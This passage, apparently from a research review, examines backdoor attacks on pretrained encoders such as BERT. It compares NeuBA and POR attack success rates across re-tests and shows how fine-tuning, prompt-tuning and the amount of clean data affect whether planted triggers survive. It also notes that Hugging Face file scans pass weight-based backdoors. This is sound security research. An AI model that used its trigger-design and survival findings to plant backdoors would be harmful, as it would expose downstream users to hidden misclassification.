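Zhang and colleagues tested NeuBA on BERT and RoBERTa, using SST-2, OLID (offensive tweets) and Enron (spam and ordinary emails). They used the six mathematical symbols as triggers, fine-tuned with five seeds, and reported the ASR for each label separately. On BERT the average ASRs ranged from 91.9% to 100%, and scores on clean text stayed near those of a benign model. They compared NeuBA with BadNet, which ties a trigger to a label as Gu and colleagues did, and with Softmax Attack.

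These averages count only the best trigger for each label under each seed. If three of the six triggers lead to "not spam" and succeed 98%, 30% and 10% of the time, only the 98% counts, although the three triggers average 46%.

Counting only the best trigger is fair if the attacker can test triggers after deployment, because they would then use only that one. It is a much weaker measure of how reliably the training plants a trigger.

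Even after this selection, the standard deviation across seeds reached 16 points. ASR can't exceed 100%, so a high average with that much spread means at least one seed had a much lower ASR. For example, four seeds at 100% and one at 65% give an average of 93% and a standard deviation of 14 points, about what the paper reports for negative sentiment. The victim normally fine-tunes once and deploys the result, so the attacker's success depends on a single seed.

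### POR's own results

Shen and colleagues trained five poisoned BERTs, one for each kind of trigger, with nine triggers in each. They fine-tuned them on Amazon reviews (positive or negative) and on Twitter posts (abusive or not), then measured the insertion count, E, on 1,000 test texts. The averages over nine triggers were:

| Trigger type | Example | E, Amazon | E, Twitter | Share of text, Amazon | Share of text, Twitter |
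|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | serendipity | 2.40 | 1.88 | 7.5% | 17.3% |
| Short tokens | uw | 2.15 | 1.98 | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| Scientists' surnames | Fermat | 2.01 | 1.39 | 4.3% | 8.1% |
| Book titles | Don Quixote | 1.90 | 1.63 | 9.1% | 19.1% |
| Emoticons | (눈_눈) | 3.08 | 2.83 | 7.1% | 17.0% |

About two copies of a trigger usually change the label. Book titles need slightly fewer copies than short tokens on both datasets, but they take up almost a fifth of a Twitter post, which a human reader would notice.

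The number of copies needed varies widely between triggers around these averages. The token "oqc" needed about three copies on Amazon and one on Twitter, while "Don Quixote" needed one copy in every test text on both datasets. Some of this variation is probably luck in training, so a difference of one insertion between two triggers may mean little. For later experiments, the same team picked nine of the better triggers and planted them together in a new BERT, again with five copies per training text. On Amazon reviews, "Don Quixote" then needed 1.98 copies on average and "Les Misérables" 1.67, up from 1.00 for both, while "Descartes" fell from 1.56 to 1.00.

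There are also no insertion counts for a clean BERT to compare against. Enough copies of almost any emotional word could change how a borderline review is classified. Shen and colleagues raise this problem for an angry emoticon, which might turn a positive review negative without any backdoor.

A second experiment covers more tasks. The team trained five more BERTs with a single short trigger each, partly to compare them with RIPPLES, and tested them on nine datasets. The average text lengths below are apparently in words.

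| Dataset | Task | Average length | Average E |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 23 | 1.00 |
| Twitter | Abuse | 37 | 1.14 |
| OLID | Abuse | 38 | 1.00 |
| Amazon | Sentiment | 99 | 1.30 |
| Jigsaw | Abuse | 104 | 1.54 |
| Yelp | Sentiment | 167 | 1.29 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 299 | 1.53 |
| Enron | Spam | 327 | 5.02 |
| Ling-Spam | Spam | 884 | 6.17 |

An E of 1.00 corresponds to an ASR of 100% with one insertion, so on short texts these backdoors are about as strong as possible. Length has little effect up to IMDB's full-length film reviews. E more than triples from IMDB to Enron, although Enron's emails are only slightly longer on average. Something about spam filtering, the method's standard example, makes the attack harder. Very long emails may contribute, because BERT takes at most 512 tokens and any trigger beyond that point is cut off.

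In nearly all these runs, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on 8,000 randomly chosen examples, even where the full dataset is much larger. A user with more data would make more updates to the encoder, which could weaken the backdoor more.

### Other encoders

For five other encoders, Shen and colleagues planted "cf" with a target of all −1 and "uw" with a target of all +1, then fine-tuned on Amazon reviews:

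| Encoder | Clean accuracy | E for "cf" | E for "uw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 94.70% | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| BART | 95.85% | 1.03 | 1.99 |
| RoBERTa | 94.80% | 1.62 | 3.13 |
| DeBERTa | 95.75% | 2.65 | 2.19 |
| ALBERT | 93.50% | 1.75 | 1.08 |

The method also works on encoders other than BERT, although one dataset and two triggers can't establish which encoders are most vulnerable. XLNet looks like the easiest target in these results, but it was the hardest when Du and colleagues tested POR on six other two-label tasks. The ASR for POR-2, averaged over triggers and tasks, was 92% on BERT, 86% on BART and 43% on XLNet. On IMDB reviews, POR-1 succeeded against XLNet only 19% of the time. The two teams used different datasets and different numbers of triggers, but an E of 1.00 on one set of product reviews is hard to reconcile with 19% on a set of film reviews.

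Zhao and colleagues also planted POR-1 in bge-large-en-v1.5, a more recent encoder that produces sentence vectors. After fine-tuning on ten tasks, its ASR was at least 94% on eight, 87% on news topics and 79% on Enron. This is evidence that the attack isn't limited to the original BERT weights.

### The first re-test of NeuBA

Shen and colleagues compared POR with three versions of NeuBA: the BERT that Zhang's team had released on Hugging Face, and two reproductions they trained themselves, one with mask symbols in the texts and one without. They measured the ASR with the trigger at the beginning of each text. They don't name the dataset.

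| Trigger | Released NeuBA | Reproduced, no masks | Reproduced, with masks | POR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≈ | 24.4% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 96.0% |
| ≡ | 98.7% | 0.8% | 92.7% | 59.8% |
| ∈ | 29.8% | 31.6% | 31.7% | 61.2% |
| ⊆ | 7.6% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 63.7% |
| ⊕ | 6.5% | 95.4% | 76.5% | 90.4% |
| ⊗ | 18.7% | 54.3% | 3.9% | 98.7% |
| Average | 31.0% | 30.6% | 36.1% | 78.3% |

Each version of NeuBA has one trigger that works more than 92% of the time, and the best trigger in the released model does exactly as well as the best one in POR. The averages look like a failed replication, but much of the gap between this table and the original paper comes from averaging over all six triggers instead of taking the best.

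Zhang and colleagues took the best trigger for each label, and a spammer needs a trigger that leads to the right label. The table doesn't show which label each trigger led to, but its figures limit how high the average over the two labels can be. In the released model, if "≡" leads to one label, the best trigger for the other can't exceed 29.8%, so the average is at most 64%, well below the original 91.9% to 100%. The same calculation gives at most 75% and 85% for the two reproductions, and at most 97% for POR.

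The insertion counts (E) also differ, averaging 5.81 for the released model, 7.02 and 7.84 for the reproductions, and 2.12 for POR. In the released model, "≡" has an E of 4.38 despite an ASR of 98.7%. If one copy flips 98.7% of texts, the remaining texts must need about 260 copies each for E to average 4.38.

Trigger position is the likely explanation. Shen and colleagues put the trigger at the start of the text when measuring ASR and at random places when measuring E, so "≡" apparently works at the start and poorly elsewhere. POR trains with triggers at random positions, so a test with random insertions favours POR. An attacker who writes the whole message can put the symbol first.

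The file list on Hugging Face's *neuba-bert* page shows that the uploader replaced the original weights some months later, in an update labelled "add pooler". If the first version had no pooler weights, standard software would have filled that layer with random numbers, and the head would not have received the vector Zhang's team had trained. Shen and colleagues published in November 2021 and don't say which version they tested. This may have made no difference, but it is a reason not to treat their 31% as conclusive for the released model.

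### Two later re-tests

Du and colleagues re-tested NeuBA and POR to compare them with UOR, and Zhao and colleagues re-tested them to evaluate their defence, Patronus. Both teams planted the backdoors themselves and fine-tuned BERT on full training sets, which range from 2,603 emails for Ling-Spam to 585,000 reviews for Yelp. Each pair of figures in the table below gives Zhao's ASR followed by Du's, in percent. Du's figures are averages over triggers.

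| Dataset | Clean BERT | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.0 / 9.6 | 75.9 / 11.9 | 100 / 83.6 | 99.6 / 99.7 |
| IMDB | 9.3 / 6.5 | 11.2 / 30.6 | 99.5 / 88.6 | 99.7 / 99.6 |
| Twitter | 7.4 / 7.9 | 26.9 / 17.3 | 98.3 / 83.1 | 99.7 / 100 |
| OLID | 30.9 / – | 87.9 / – | 100 / – | 100 / – |
| Enron | 0.4 / 1.8 | 31.5 / 1.8 | 58.6 / 48.8 | 35.4 / 78.5 |
| Ling-Spam | 4.1 / 1.0 | 40.9 / 4.5 | 98.5 / 53.6 | 98.1 / 74.8 |
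| SST-5 | 25.3 / 35.8 | 74.5 / 70.8 | 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 |
| AGNews | 5.6 / 4.4 | 34.8 / 38.7 | 78.0 / 95.3 | 91.4 / 98.5 |
| Yelp | 12.1 / 10.0 | 23.8 / 37.3 | 80.1 / 99.6 | 95.4 / 97.2 |

The other columns have to be compared with the clean column. A clean BERT already makes the mistake the attacker wants on 31% of the OLID tweets, because offensive language is hard to classify. NeuBA scored 87.9% there, so it still flipped about 82% of the tweets a clean model would have classified correctly. On IMDB it scored 11.2% against a clean baseline of 9.3%, so it flipped about 2% of the texts a clean model would have got right. In Du's test on Enron, NeuBA and the clean model both scored 1.8%.

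POR outperforms NeuBA on every dataset in both papers. In both, its ASR is above 83% on SST-2, IMDB, Twitter and SST-5, a five-rating version of the film-review task. It also reaches 80% or more on Yelp after fine-tuning on 585,000 reviews, so its success isn't limited to the 8,000-example runs. POR is again weak on Enron, as it now has been in three sets of experiments, making this one of the better-supported findings about it.

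Poisoning hardly changes accuracy on clean text. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned encoders scored within 2.3 points of clean ones, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so a user who checks only accuracy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

The attacks weaken further with more labels. Du and colleagues planted 15 triggers and fine-tuned on Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics and on the 14-category encyclopedia task. NeuBA's average ASR was 20% on the Yahoo questions and 4% on the encyclopedia task. POR-1 scored 67% and 54%, and POR-2 scored 37% and 66%.

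### Why the NeuBA results disagree

Text length alone can't explain why NeuBA's success rate differs between SST-2 and IMDB. In Zhao's experiments, the rate fell from 75.9% on short SST-2 sentences to 11.2% on long IMDB reviews, which is consistent with a few triggers having less influence in a longer text. But Du and colleagues found the reverse, with 11.9% on SST-2 and 30.6% on IMDB. Length could still matter within each experiment.

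A difference in trigger selection doesn't explain the low figures either. Besides the average over triggers, Du and colleagues report an average over labels that uses the best trigger for each label, which is essentially Zhang's rule. By this second measure, NeuBA scored 7% on SST-2 and 2% on Enron, while the original paper reports at least 91.9% on both.

The number of insertions is harder to judge. Du and colleagues mention inserting several copies, but Zhao and colleagues don't say how many copies each test text contained. Position may matter more. Both teams put triggers at random places in the poisoning texts, so their versions of NeuBA may not respond more strongly to triggers at the start of a text, as the released model appears to.

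The disagreement corresponds more closely to the choice of triggers. Du and colleagues planted three triggers ("cf", "tq" and "mn") for the two-label tasks and the six mathematical symbols for SST-5, AGNews and Yelp, while Zhao and colleagues planted six triggers throughout. Their NeuBA results are within 14 points of each other on the tasks where both teams used six triggers, and within four on SST-5 and AGNews, but differ by as much as 64 points where one team used three and the other six. This is only a clue, because the tasks with matching trigger counts also differ from those without. It fits the earlier argument that several triggers with different targets force the encoder to tell triggers apart.

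Some of the reproductions may not have trained NeuBA for long enough. Zhang's team continued pretraining for 40,000 steps. Du and colleagues report 15 passes through the poisoning data for UOR but five in their appendix on baselines. If the five passes also apply to NeuBA and POR, and not just to the task-specific attacks in the same appendix, UOR was trained for three times as many passes as they were.

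A further test by Du and colleagues supports this explanation. They adapted the poisoned BERT by prompt-tuning, which trains a few added input vectors and normally leaves the encoder's weights fixed. NeuBA's attack success was still only 18% on SST-2 and 12% on Enron, while POR-2 reached 100% and 97%. Fine-tuning can't have erased a backdoor from weights that didn't change, so this copy of NeuBA was probably weak from the start.

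Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that planting a backdoor usually has some effect. They tried to poison 440 models across eight families of encoder, and only four attempts failed, all of them with NeuBA. They also planted NeuBA in GPT-Neo, a text-generating model with 1.3 billion parameters, and found ASRs of 94% to 96% on Twitter, AGNews and Yelp, compared with 24% to 35% for BERT. The GPT-Neo figures need some caution because the clean baseline printed beside them matches one from a BERT experiment in all eight numbers, so one of the two baselines was probably copied by mistake.

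Chance may explain more of the gap between the two teams' results than either team allows. Both say they repeated each experiment five times and averaged the results. But the SST-2 test set has 872 sentences, and every undefended SST-2 accuracy for BERT in both papers corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. For example, 92.09% is 803 out of 872. Averages of five different runs would usually fall between whole numbers. The accuracies on Ling-Spam's 580 test emails show the same pattern. The figures therefore look like single runs, or repeats that all used the same seed. Zhang's results varied by up to 16 points between seeds, even after the best triggers were selected, so two single runs could easily differ by 20 or 30 points, though a gap of 64 points would still be surprising.

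Every re-test of NeuBA comes from a paper introducing its own attack or defence. Shen and colleagues introduced POR, and Du and colleagues introduced UOR, so both new attacks look better if NeuBA performs poorly. Zhao and colleagues introduced a defence, which looks better against strong attacks, and their NeuBA figures are higher on five of the eight shared datasets. These incentives can affect results without any dishonesty, if researchers tune their own method carefully but run the baseline with default settings. The Du and Zhao papers also have three authors in common, so they aren't independent checks on each other.

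POR outperforms NeuBA in all three re-tests, by enough that I expect the advantage to hold in a fairer comparison. I read the original NeuBA figures as showing what a good trigger can achieve under favourable conditions. A better test, which would take little compute, would be to fine-tune the released model with about 20 seeds, try every trigger both at the start and at random positions, and publish all the results.

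### The public checkpoints

Both founding teams published poisoned encoders on Hugging Face. Zhang's team released a BERT and a RoBERTa, the latter on the *neuba-roberta* page. Hugging Face counted 13 downloads of the BERT in one month, compared with the tens of millions that Cloudsmith lists for the standard BERT-base.

The NeuBA page also had no model card, where uploaders normally describe a model and its risks. In May 2026 the only entry in its Hugging Face discussion section was an automated request to add the weights in another file format. Readers who know the name NeuBA will understand what the model is, but the page has no explanation for anyone else.

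Shen and colleagues uploaded their model to Hugging Face to see whether the hub would accept it, openly stating that it contained a backdoor. The upload went through without obstruction. They also reported the model to Hugging Face, which confirmed that the threat was serious. The model remained public as Lujia's *backdoored_bert*.

That page also shows the limits of the hub's file checks. In April 2025 it displayed a "Safe" badge beside the main weights file of a model that its own uploader calls backdoored. The badge concerns the file, not the behaviour of a classifier built from it. PyTorch models traditionally use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a user opens the file, so a hostile upload could install malware. The newer safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only the numbers. For NeuBA's BERT, Hugging Face lists four pickle imports, all ordinary components for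 storing and rebuilding arrays of numbers.

A target-vector backdoor is stored entirely in the model's weights and needs no hostile code, so checks for malware and suspicious imports can work correctly and still pass the model. To find the backdoor, a hub would have to run the encoder on many texts and look for words that collapse its outputs to nearly the same vector, which takes far more computation than scanning a file.

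There appears to be no confirmed case of someone using such a backdoor against a deployed classifier. The closest public report concerns two BERT classifiers on Hugging Face, one for toxic comments and one for film reviews. A researcher's detection algorithm flagged both as probably backdoored, and the researcher published test texts that made them misbehave. Those texts shared similar linguistic patterns, so the suspected trigger would be what *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls "dynamic", meaning a style or sentence structure rather than a fixed word. NeuBA and POR use fixed words or symbols. The flagged models were also already fine-tuned for one task, so nothing suggests that they inherited a target vector from a poisoned encoder. A classifier can also learn an odd response to a sentence pattern from its training data without anyone planting it.

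The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A victim would see normal accuracy and an occasional misclassified message, and most spam filters let some spam through anyway.

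## Experiments on what fine-tuning erases and what it leaves

A user's training data normally contains no texts with trigger words, so the fine-tuning loss has no term that pushes the [CLS] output for such texts away from the target vector. That output changes only when training on clean texts updates weights that both kinds of text share.

### The effect of one training step

How far the triggered output moves depends on how much the two kinds of text share. The following derivation is a simplified illustration and doesn't come from the attack papers. Let h(x) be the [CLS] vector of a clean training text x, and let J(x) be the matrix of its derivatives, with one row for each entry of the vector and one column for each weight. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h(x). One step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η changes the weights by −η · J(x)ᵀ · g. To first order,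 the output for a triggered text x* then changes by:

Δh(x*) ≈ −η · J(x*) · J(x)ᵀ · g

This change is small if the learning rate is small or if the classifier already handles the clean text well. With two labels and a head that acts directly on h, g equals (p − y) · w, where p is the predicted probability of class 1, y is 1 or 0 depending on the true label, and w is the difference between the two labels' weights. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 98%, g is only 2% as long as w.

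The change is also small if the two outputs depend on different weights, because J(x*) · J(x)ᵀ is then small. For example, an encoder with three weights might output a single number, the sum of each weight times one feature of the text. A clean text has the features (3, 1, 0) and a triggered text has (1, 0, 4), where the third feature responds to the trigger. The dot product of the clean features with themselves is 10, and their dot product with the triggered features is 3, so a training step on the clean text that moves its output by 1 moves the triggered output by 0.3. If the training text also contained the trigger and had the features (3, 1, 1), its dot product with the triggered features would be 7 instead of 3.

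In BERT, each token has its own input vector, which receives a gradient only when the token appears in a training batch. A symbol that never appears in the user's texts therefore keeps almost the same input vector during fine-tuning. The trigger "cf" is less protected because, as Wei and colleagues note, BERT's tokenizer splits it into "c" and "##f", and both pieces can occur in ordinary text. Fine-tuning can still change the model's output for any trigger, since nearly all of the network's other weights are used for every text.

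Small changes can add up over thousands of steps. Judging by the formula, a higher learning rate should erase more of the backdoor, and so should new examples that the classifier still gets wrong. Further passes over examples it has already learned should erase less. This is only a rough guide because Adam rescales the gradient for each weight, so a small g doesn't shrink the step in proportion. A trigger's label also changes only if its [CLS] vector moves far enough to cross a boundary of the classification head.

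### Triggers that occur in the user's data

The argument fails if the trigger appears in the user's texts and activates the backdoor there. If a trigger word occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, and the encoder gives all of those reviews the target vector, the head can't tell them apart. The loss on them then stays high until training breaks the link between the word and the vector.

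Zhang and colleagues sorted triggers by their similarity to the user's data. They connected each token to the 500 tokens with the most similar input vectors. Level 1 consisted of tokens that appear in the fine-tuning data, Level 2 of their neighbours, and so on up to Level 4. They drew six triggers at random from each level. Level 1 triggers had a much lower average attack success rate (ASR) than the others, under 20% on Enron. At higher levels, the average rose and the results varied less.

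The experiment followed up on a weak trigger, the fourth of NeuBA's six symbols, which is ⊆ in the order of the paper's list. When Shen and colleagues tested the released NeuBA model, ⊆ also needed the most insertions, 6.93 on average.

Shen and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result for POR. They chose nine words from the 8,000 Amazon reviews used for fine-tuning, planted them all as triggers in one BERT, and then measured the insertion count (E). In the table below, a word's appearances divided by 8,000 is the average number of copies already in a review.

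| Word | Appearances | Copies already in a review | E | Total copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40,124 | 5.0 | 1.72 | 6.7 |
| of | 15,937 | 2.0 | 2.81 | 4.8 |
| that | 8,055 | 1.0 | 4.29 | 5.3 |
| one | 3,959 | 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.6 |
| had | 2,040 | 0.3 | 2.52 | 2.8 |
| way | 1,022 | 0.1 | 2.52 | 2.6 |
| going | 512 | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.8 |
| already | 256 | 0.0 | 3.16 | 3.2 |
| useful | 128 | 0.0 | 3.46 | 3.5 |

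E counts only the copies of a trigger that the attacker adds. By this measure, "the" is the best trigger even though it appears 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data, and Shen and colleagues conclude that a trigger's frequency there may not matter. If the copies already in a review are counted too, "the" needs the most copies, and the four most common words all need more than the other five. These totals are approximate because they assume that the test reviews resemble the training reviews and that natural copies have the same effect as inserted ones.

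Relevance to the task had a clearer effect. Shen and colleagues planted six sentiment words and three neutral words in another BERT and fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews:

| Kind of word | Word | Appearances | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | great | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| Positive | love | 1,303 | 4.75 |
| Positive | best | 1,215 | 3.20 |
| Negative | bad | 931 | 14.8 |
| Negative | waste | 536 | 4.32 |
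| Negative | disappointed | 492 | 2.58 |
| Neutral | one | 3,969 | 4.28 |
| Neutral | can | 2,435 | 2.13 |
| Neutral | have | 1,483 | 3.07 |

"Bad" needed almost 15 copies, while "can", which is more than twice as common, needed about two. Shen and colleagues suggest that a sentiment classifier has to adjust how it processes sentiment words, which overwrites the backdoor. Within both the positive and the negative group, more frequent words needed more copies, so frequency may matter mainly for words that help to predict the label. The neutral word "one" gives a rough check on reproducibility, because it needed 4.13 copies in the first model and 4.28 in this one.

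The ordinary meanings of the trigger words complicate these results. If the backdoor linked "bad" to the positive label, each extra copy would also make the review sound more negative, counteracting the backdoor. If it linked "disappointed" to the negative label, two or three copies might change the label without any backdoor. The paper doesn't give the label for each trigger or the insertion counts for a clean BERT, so the contribution of fine-tuning is uncertain.

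The choice of target vector also affects the insertion count. Shen and colleagues combined three short triggers with three vectors (all −1, all +1, and half of each), planted one combination at a time, and repeated the fine-tuning and testing ten times. Changing the vector altered the count more often than changing the trigger did, at a lenient significance level of 0.1. This may be because a vector far from the head's boundary can move further before its label changes. The number of tokens in a trigger had no clear effect. "Antidisestablishmentarianism", which BERT splits into eight tokens, needed 1.06 copies on Amazon reviews, while the two-token "arcane" needed 1.91.

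### How many copies the encoder learned to expect

Shen and colleagues poisoned five BERTs with the same nine triggers but a different number of copies in each training text. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, the average insertion counts were:

| Copies per poisoned text | Average E |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.77 |
| 7 | 3.87 |
| 9 | 10.09 |

The paper reports an average of 4.98 for seven copies, but its nine individual values average 3.87. Either way, an encoder trained with nine copies in every poisoned text needed about ten to respond. Shen and colleagues suspect that inserting many copies during training makes the encoder respond only when many are present.

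This helps to explain how "the" could still work as a trigger after fine-tuning. In the common-word experiment, the poisoned Wikipedia passages presumably contained the usual five added copies of "the", on top of any already there. The clean passages contained only the natural copies, and POR's clean-text loss trained the encoder to give those passages normal [CLS] vectors. The encoder therefore had to ignore an ordinary number of "the"s and respond to an unusually large one. Shen and colleagues did find that a few copies of "the" left the output normal and that the target vector appeared only above a certain number.

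An Amazon review with five "the"s would then not activate the backdoor, so it acts as clean text during fine-tuning. The argument that the backdoor survives fine-tuning applies to "the" much as it does to a rare symbol, because the condition that activates the backdoor is uncommon in the user's data even though the word is common.

NeuBA has no loss term that keeps the [CLS] vector of clean text normal. If its trigger is an ordinary word, a single natural occurrence may produce a vector close to the target, and fine-tuning on texts that contain the word would directly correct that output. This would explain the poor results of Level 1 triggers.

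The two experiments also use different measures. In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues inserted one trigger into each text and counted successes. A POR word with an average E of three or four would also fail in many texts under that rule, so the two experiments may disagree less about common words than their conclusions suggest.

Using five copies can't by itself explain the results for common words, since the rare triggers in the table above also had five copies per text and needed only 1.77. The clean-text loss may have trained the encoder to ignore single copies of common words but not of rare triggers, because clean Wikipedia passages contain "already" and "useful" but hardly ever "uw". A direct test would plant the same common words with one copy and with five, under both POR's loss and NeuBA's, and compare the output vectors before and after fine-tuning.

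Shen and colleagues advise attackers to use fairly common words that are unrelated to most tasks, and to insert only one to three copies during poisoning. These recommendations conflict when the word is as common as "the". A passage with one added copy looks much like a clean passage, so the encoder would have little basis for telling them apart.

Inserting more copies of the trigger at test time can partly make up for a weakened backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of copies from one to five, NeuBA's ASR for negative sentiment rose from 93.1% to 97.5%, and the standard deviation across seeds fell from 13.7 points to 5.0. For the "not spam" label on Enron, the ASR rose only from 92.5% to 94.0%, and the standard deviation fell only from 14.5 points to 11.8. Under some seeds, repeating the trigger apparently didn't restore the target label.

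### Learning rate and number of passes

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for five epochs with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 32, which is about 10,500 steps on SST-2's 67,349 training examples. The best triggers still succeeded at least 93% of the time on average, so the backdoor can survive thousands of updates at a low learning rate.

Higher learning rates significantly reduced NeuBA's ASR on all three text tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest a high rate as a possible defence but warn that it can also lower accuracy on clean text. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) gives 0.00002 to 0.00005 as the normal range for BERT, and in its experiments backdoors aimed at a known task began to fade at the top of that range. NeuBA's main results come from the bottom of the range, where a backdoor is most likely to survive. A user who chose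 0.00005 might erase more of the backdoor.

Extra passes over the same data had a limited effect. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT with nine POR triggers for 25 passes and measured the insertion counts after each one. For most triggers, E rose gradually and then levelled off, though it spiked for some at the twelfth pass. Clean accuracy was above 94% after the first pass and then stayed between 94% and 95%.

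This fits the formula, because the gradients shrink once the classifier has learned its examples. Shen and colleagues give the similar explanation that repeated passes add no new information. A learning rate that falls during training, as is common for BERT, would also make E level off. Whatever the cause, a user can't count on removing the backdoor by training for longer on the same reviews.

### How much clean data erases the backdoor

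Fine-tuning on new data was more effective at erasing the backdoor. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the same poisoned BERT on random samples of 1,000 to 512,000 Amazon reviews. With small samples, the insertion counts of most triggers stayed about the same. Most began to rise at 128,000 reviews. By then, two triggers had largely stopped working: an angry emoticon and the word "serendipity", which the paper elsewhere recommends as a good trigger. They describe the attack as neutralised at 512,000 reviews.

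The number of copies each trigger needed varied erratically when fine-tuning used well below 128,000 reviews. With 8,000 reviews, "Don Quixote" needed almost twice as many copies as the angry emoticon, but with 16,000 the emoticon needed far more than "Don Quixote". Shen and colleagues attribute this to the different samples, which can push the weights in different directions. An attacker who tests a trigger on one sample therefore can't be sure how well it will work after a victim trains on another.

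In their paper on LMSanitator, Wei and colleagues write that Shen and colleagues found a significant drop in trigger effectiveness above 32,000 training examples. The text of the POR paper mentions no threshold at 32,000 and puts the general weakening at 128,000. Wei and colleagues may have read the lower figure off the plotted curves or confused it with a separate result about poisoning data, in which triggers survived better when the attacker used more than 30,000 clean and 30,000 triggered samples.

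Wei and colleagues planted POR in RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned the model on AG News, a four-topic news dataset, and found that the ASR fell gradually as the training set grew. With 6,000 articles, the outputs for triggered texts were already far from the target vector. Weaker poisoning may be part of the reason. Their standard set-up uses 5,000 triggered texts per trigger, compared with 20,000 in the POR paper, and Shen and colleagues found that small poisoning sets produce weaker backdoors. The encoder and the task also differed.

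The upper threshold is also uncertain. POR still succeeded at least 80% of the time in the two re-tests that used 585,000 Yelp reviews, which is hard to reconcile with complete neutralisation at 512,000 Amazon reviews. The learning rate, the number of passes and the strength of the poisoning could all shift the point at which a backdoor disappears, and the Yelp task has five labels instead of two. The evidence suggests that more clean data tends to weaken the backdoor, but it does not establish a fixed number of examples that makes an encoder safe.

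Shen and colleagues argue that most users have too little data to be protected. They counted 221 text-classification datasets on Hugging Face, and about three-quarters had fewer than 100,000 examples. This is a reasonable guide to how much data hobbyists and small companies have, but less so for the large email provider in their attack scenario, which could have many millions of labelled messages.

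*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes three text-generating models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, whose backdoors survived the clean instruction and reinforcement training that followed pretraining. Those backdoors came from poisoned pretraining documents and did not use target vectors.

### Tuning with a frozen encoder

Many users now avoid updating the whole encoder, because they would have to store a full copy for every task. They freeze its weights and train a small number of added parameters:

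- **Soft prompts** are trainable vectors that the user adds to the input. One version, P-tuning v2, adds them at every attention layer, as does the closely related prefix-tuning.
- **Adapters** are small trainable layers between the existing ones.
- **LoRA** adds the product of two small matrices to some of the encoder's large weight matrices.

In the formula for one training step, J now has columns only for the added parameters. The weights the attacker trained don't change, but the output still can, because it also depends on the added parameters. The triggered output stays exactly as the attacker set it only if the user trains just the classification head.

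Wei and colleagues compared full fine-tuning and prompt-tuning directly in the AG News experiment. The ASR fell with more data under full fine-tuning but stayed high under prompt-tuning. In a t-SNE plot of the results with 6,000 articles, the prompt-tuned outputs lay close to the target vector and the fine-tuned ones far from it. t-SNE draws high-dimensional vectors on a flat map and can distort the distances between groups, but a second measurement supports the plot. After prompt-tuning, the outputs for triggered texts usually had the same sign as the target vector in more than 90% of entries, compared with less than 70% for clean texts.

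Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Obliviate*, a paper about a defence for such models, tested more methods of this kind. They planted six triggers in RoBERTa and BERT and trained on 6,000 examples per task. Their basic ASR counts a success if any of the six triggers causes a mistake, which makes high scores easier to reach. They also took each trigger's success rate for its best label and averaged these rates over the six triggers. For RoBERTa without the defence, those averages were:

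| Attack and tuning method | SST-2 | AG News | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR, adapters | 99.9% | 99.8% | 91.1% |
| POR, LoRA | 95.1% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| POR, prefix-tuning | 98.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| NeuBA, adapters | 83.5% | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| NeuBA, LoRA | 97.0% | 65.8% | 75.0% |
| NeuBA, prefix-tuning | 96.0% | 87.7% | 79.9% |

POR survived almost intact in all nine tests, and NeuBA's lowest average was about 66%. The added parameters made up 0.4% to 1.4% of the model, so the user had few weights to counteract the backdoor with.

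Freezing the encoder doesn't guarantee the attacker's success. Wei and colleagues tested NeuBA and POR with P-tuning v2 in 48 combinations of attack, encoder and task. The attack success rate was above 99% in 19 of them but below 50% in 11, even though a success again required only one of six triggers to work. Wei and colleagues suggest that P-tuning v2 relies less on the encoder's original weights because it adds more parameters than simpler prompts do.

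NeuBA and POR were again weak on Enron spam email, where ASR across the four encoders ranged from 13% to 60% for NeuBA and from 27% to 99% for POR. Since the encoders' weights never changed, erasure cannot be the only reason the two attacks have difficulty with Enron. A single trigger may also have too little influence in a long email.

Some attacks also succeeded despite a low overall ASR. On a set of text messages, POR in BERT-large had an overall ASR of only 21.6%, but the average of the separate rates for spam and ordinary messages was 52.4%. About 13% of the messages were spam, so these figures imply that the triggers worked on roughly 94% of the spam and 11% of the ordinary messages, which is close to ideal for a spammer.

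The clearest failure in Kim and colleagues' experiments was NeuBA in BERT with prefix-tuning. On SST-2, its six triggers had an average success rate of 17%, compared with 98% with adapters. Counting an input as a success if any of the six triggers worked raised the prefix-tuning rate only to 42%. If both tests used the same poisoned BERT, as seems likely, the backdoor was still in the frozen weights and the prefix vectors suppressed it. Prefix-tuning gives the [CLS] position extra vectors to attend to in every layer, which could leave less attention for the trigger.

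## Evidence from inside the poisoned encoder

Most of the fine-tuning experiments measure a backdoor by the labels the fine-tuned classifier predicts. A few studies instead examine the encoder itself, by swapping parts between a poisoned and a clean model, reading the attention weights, comparing output vectors, or resetting parts of the network to see whether the backdoor survives.

### Swapping the embeddings

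Apart from the small pooler, BERT consists of the embeddings, which supply each token's starting vector, and the twelve layers that process those vectors. An attacker could put a backdoor in the embeddings, by giving a rare word an unusual starting vector that disrupts processing in normal layers, or in the layers, by training them to respond to the word's unchanged vector.

Shen and colleagues built two hybrids from a clean BERT and a POR-poisoned one. They ran 200 clean and 200 triggered texts through the hybrids and the original models, then compared the outputs by cosine similarity. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

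| Hybrid | Compared with | Clean texts | Triggered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
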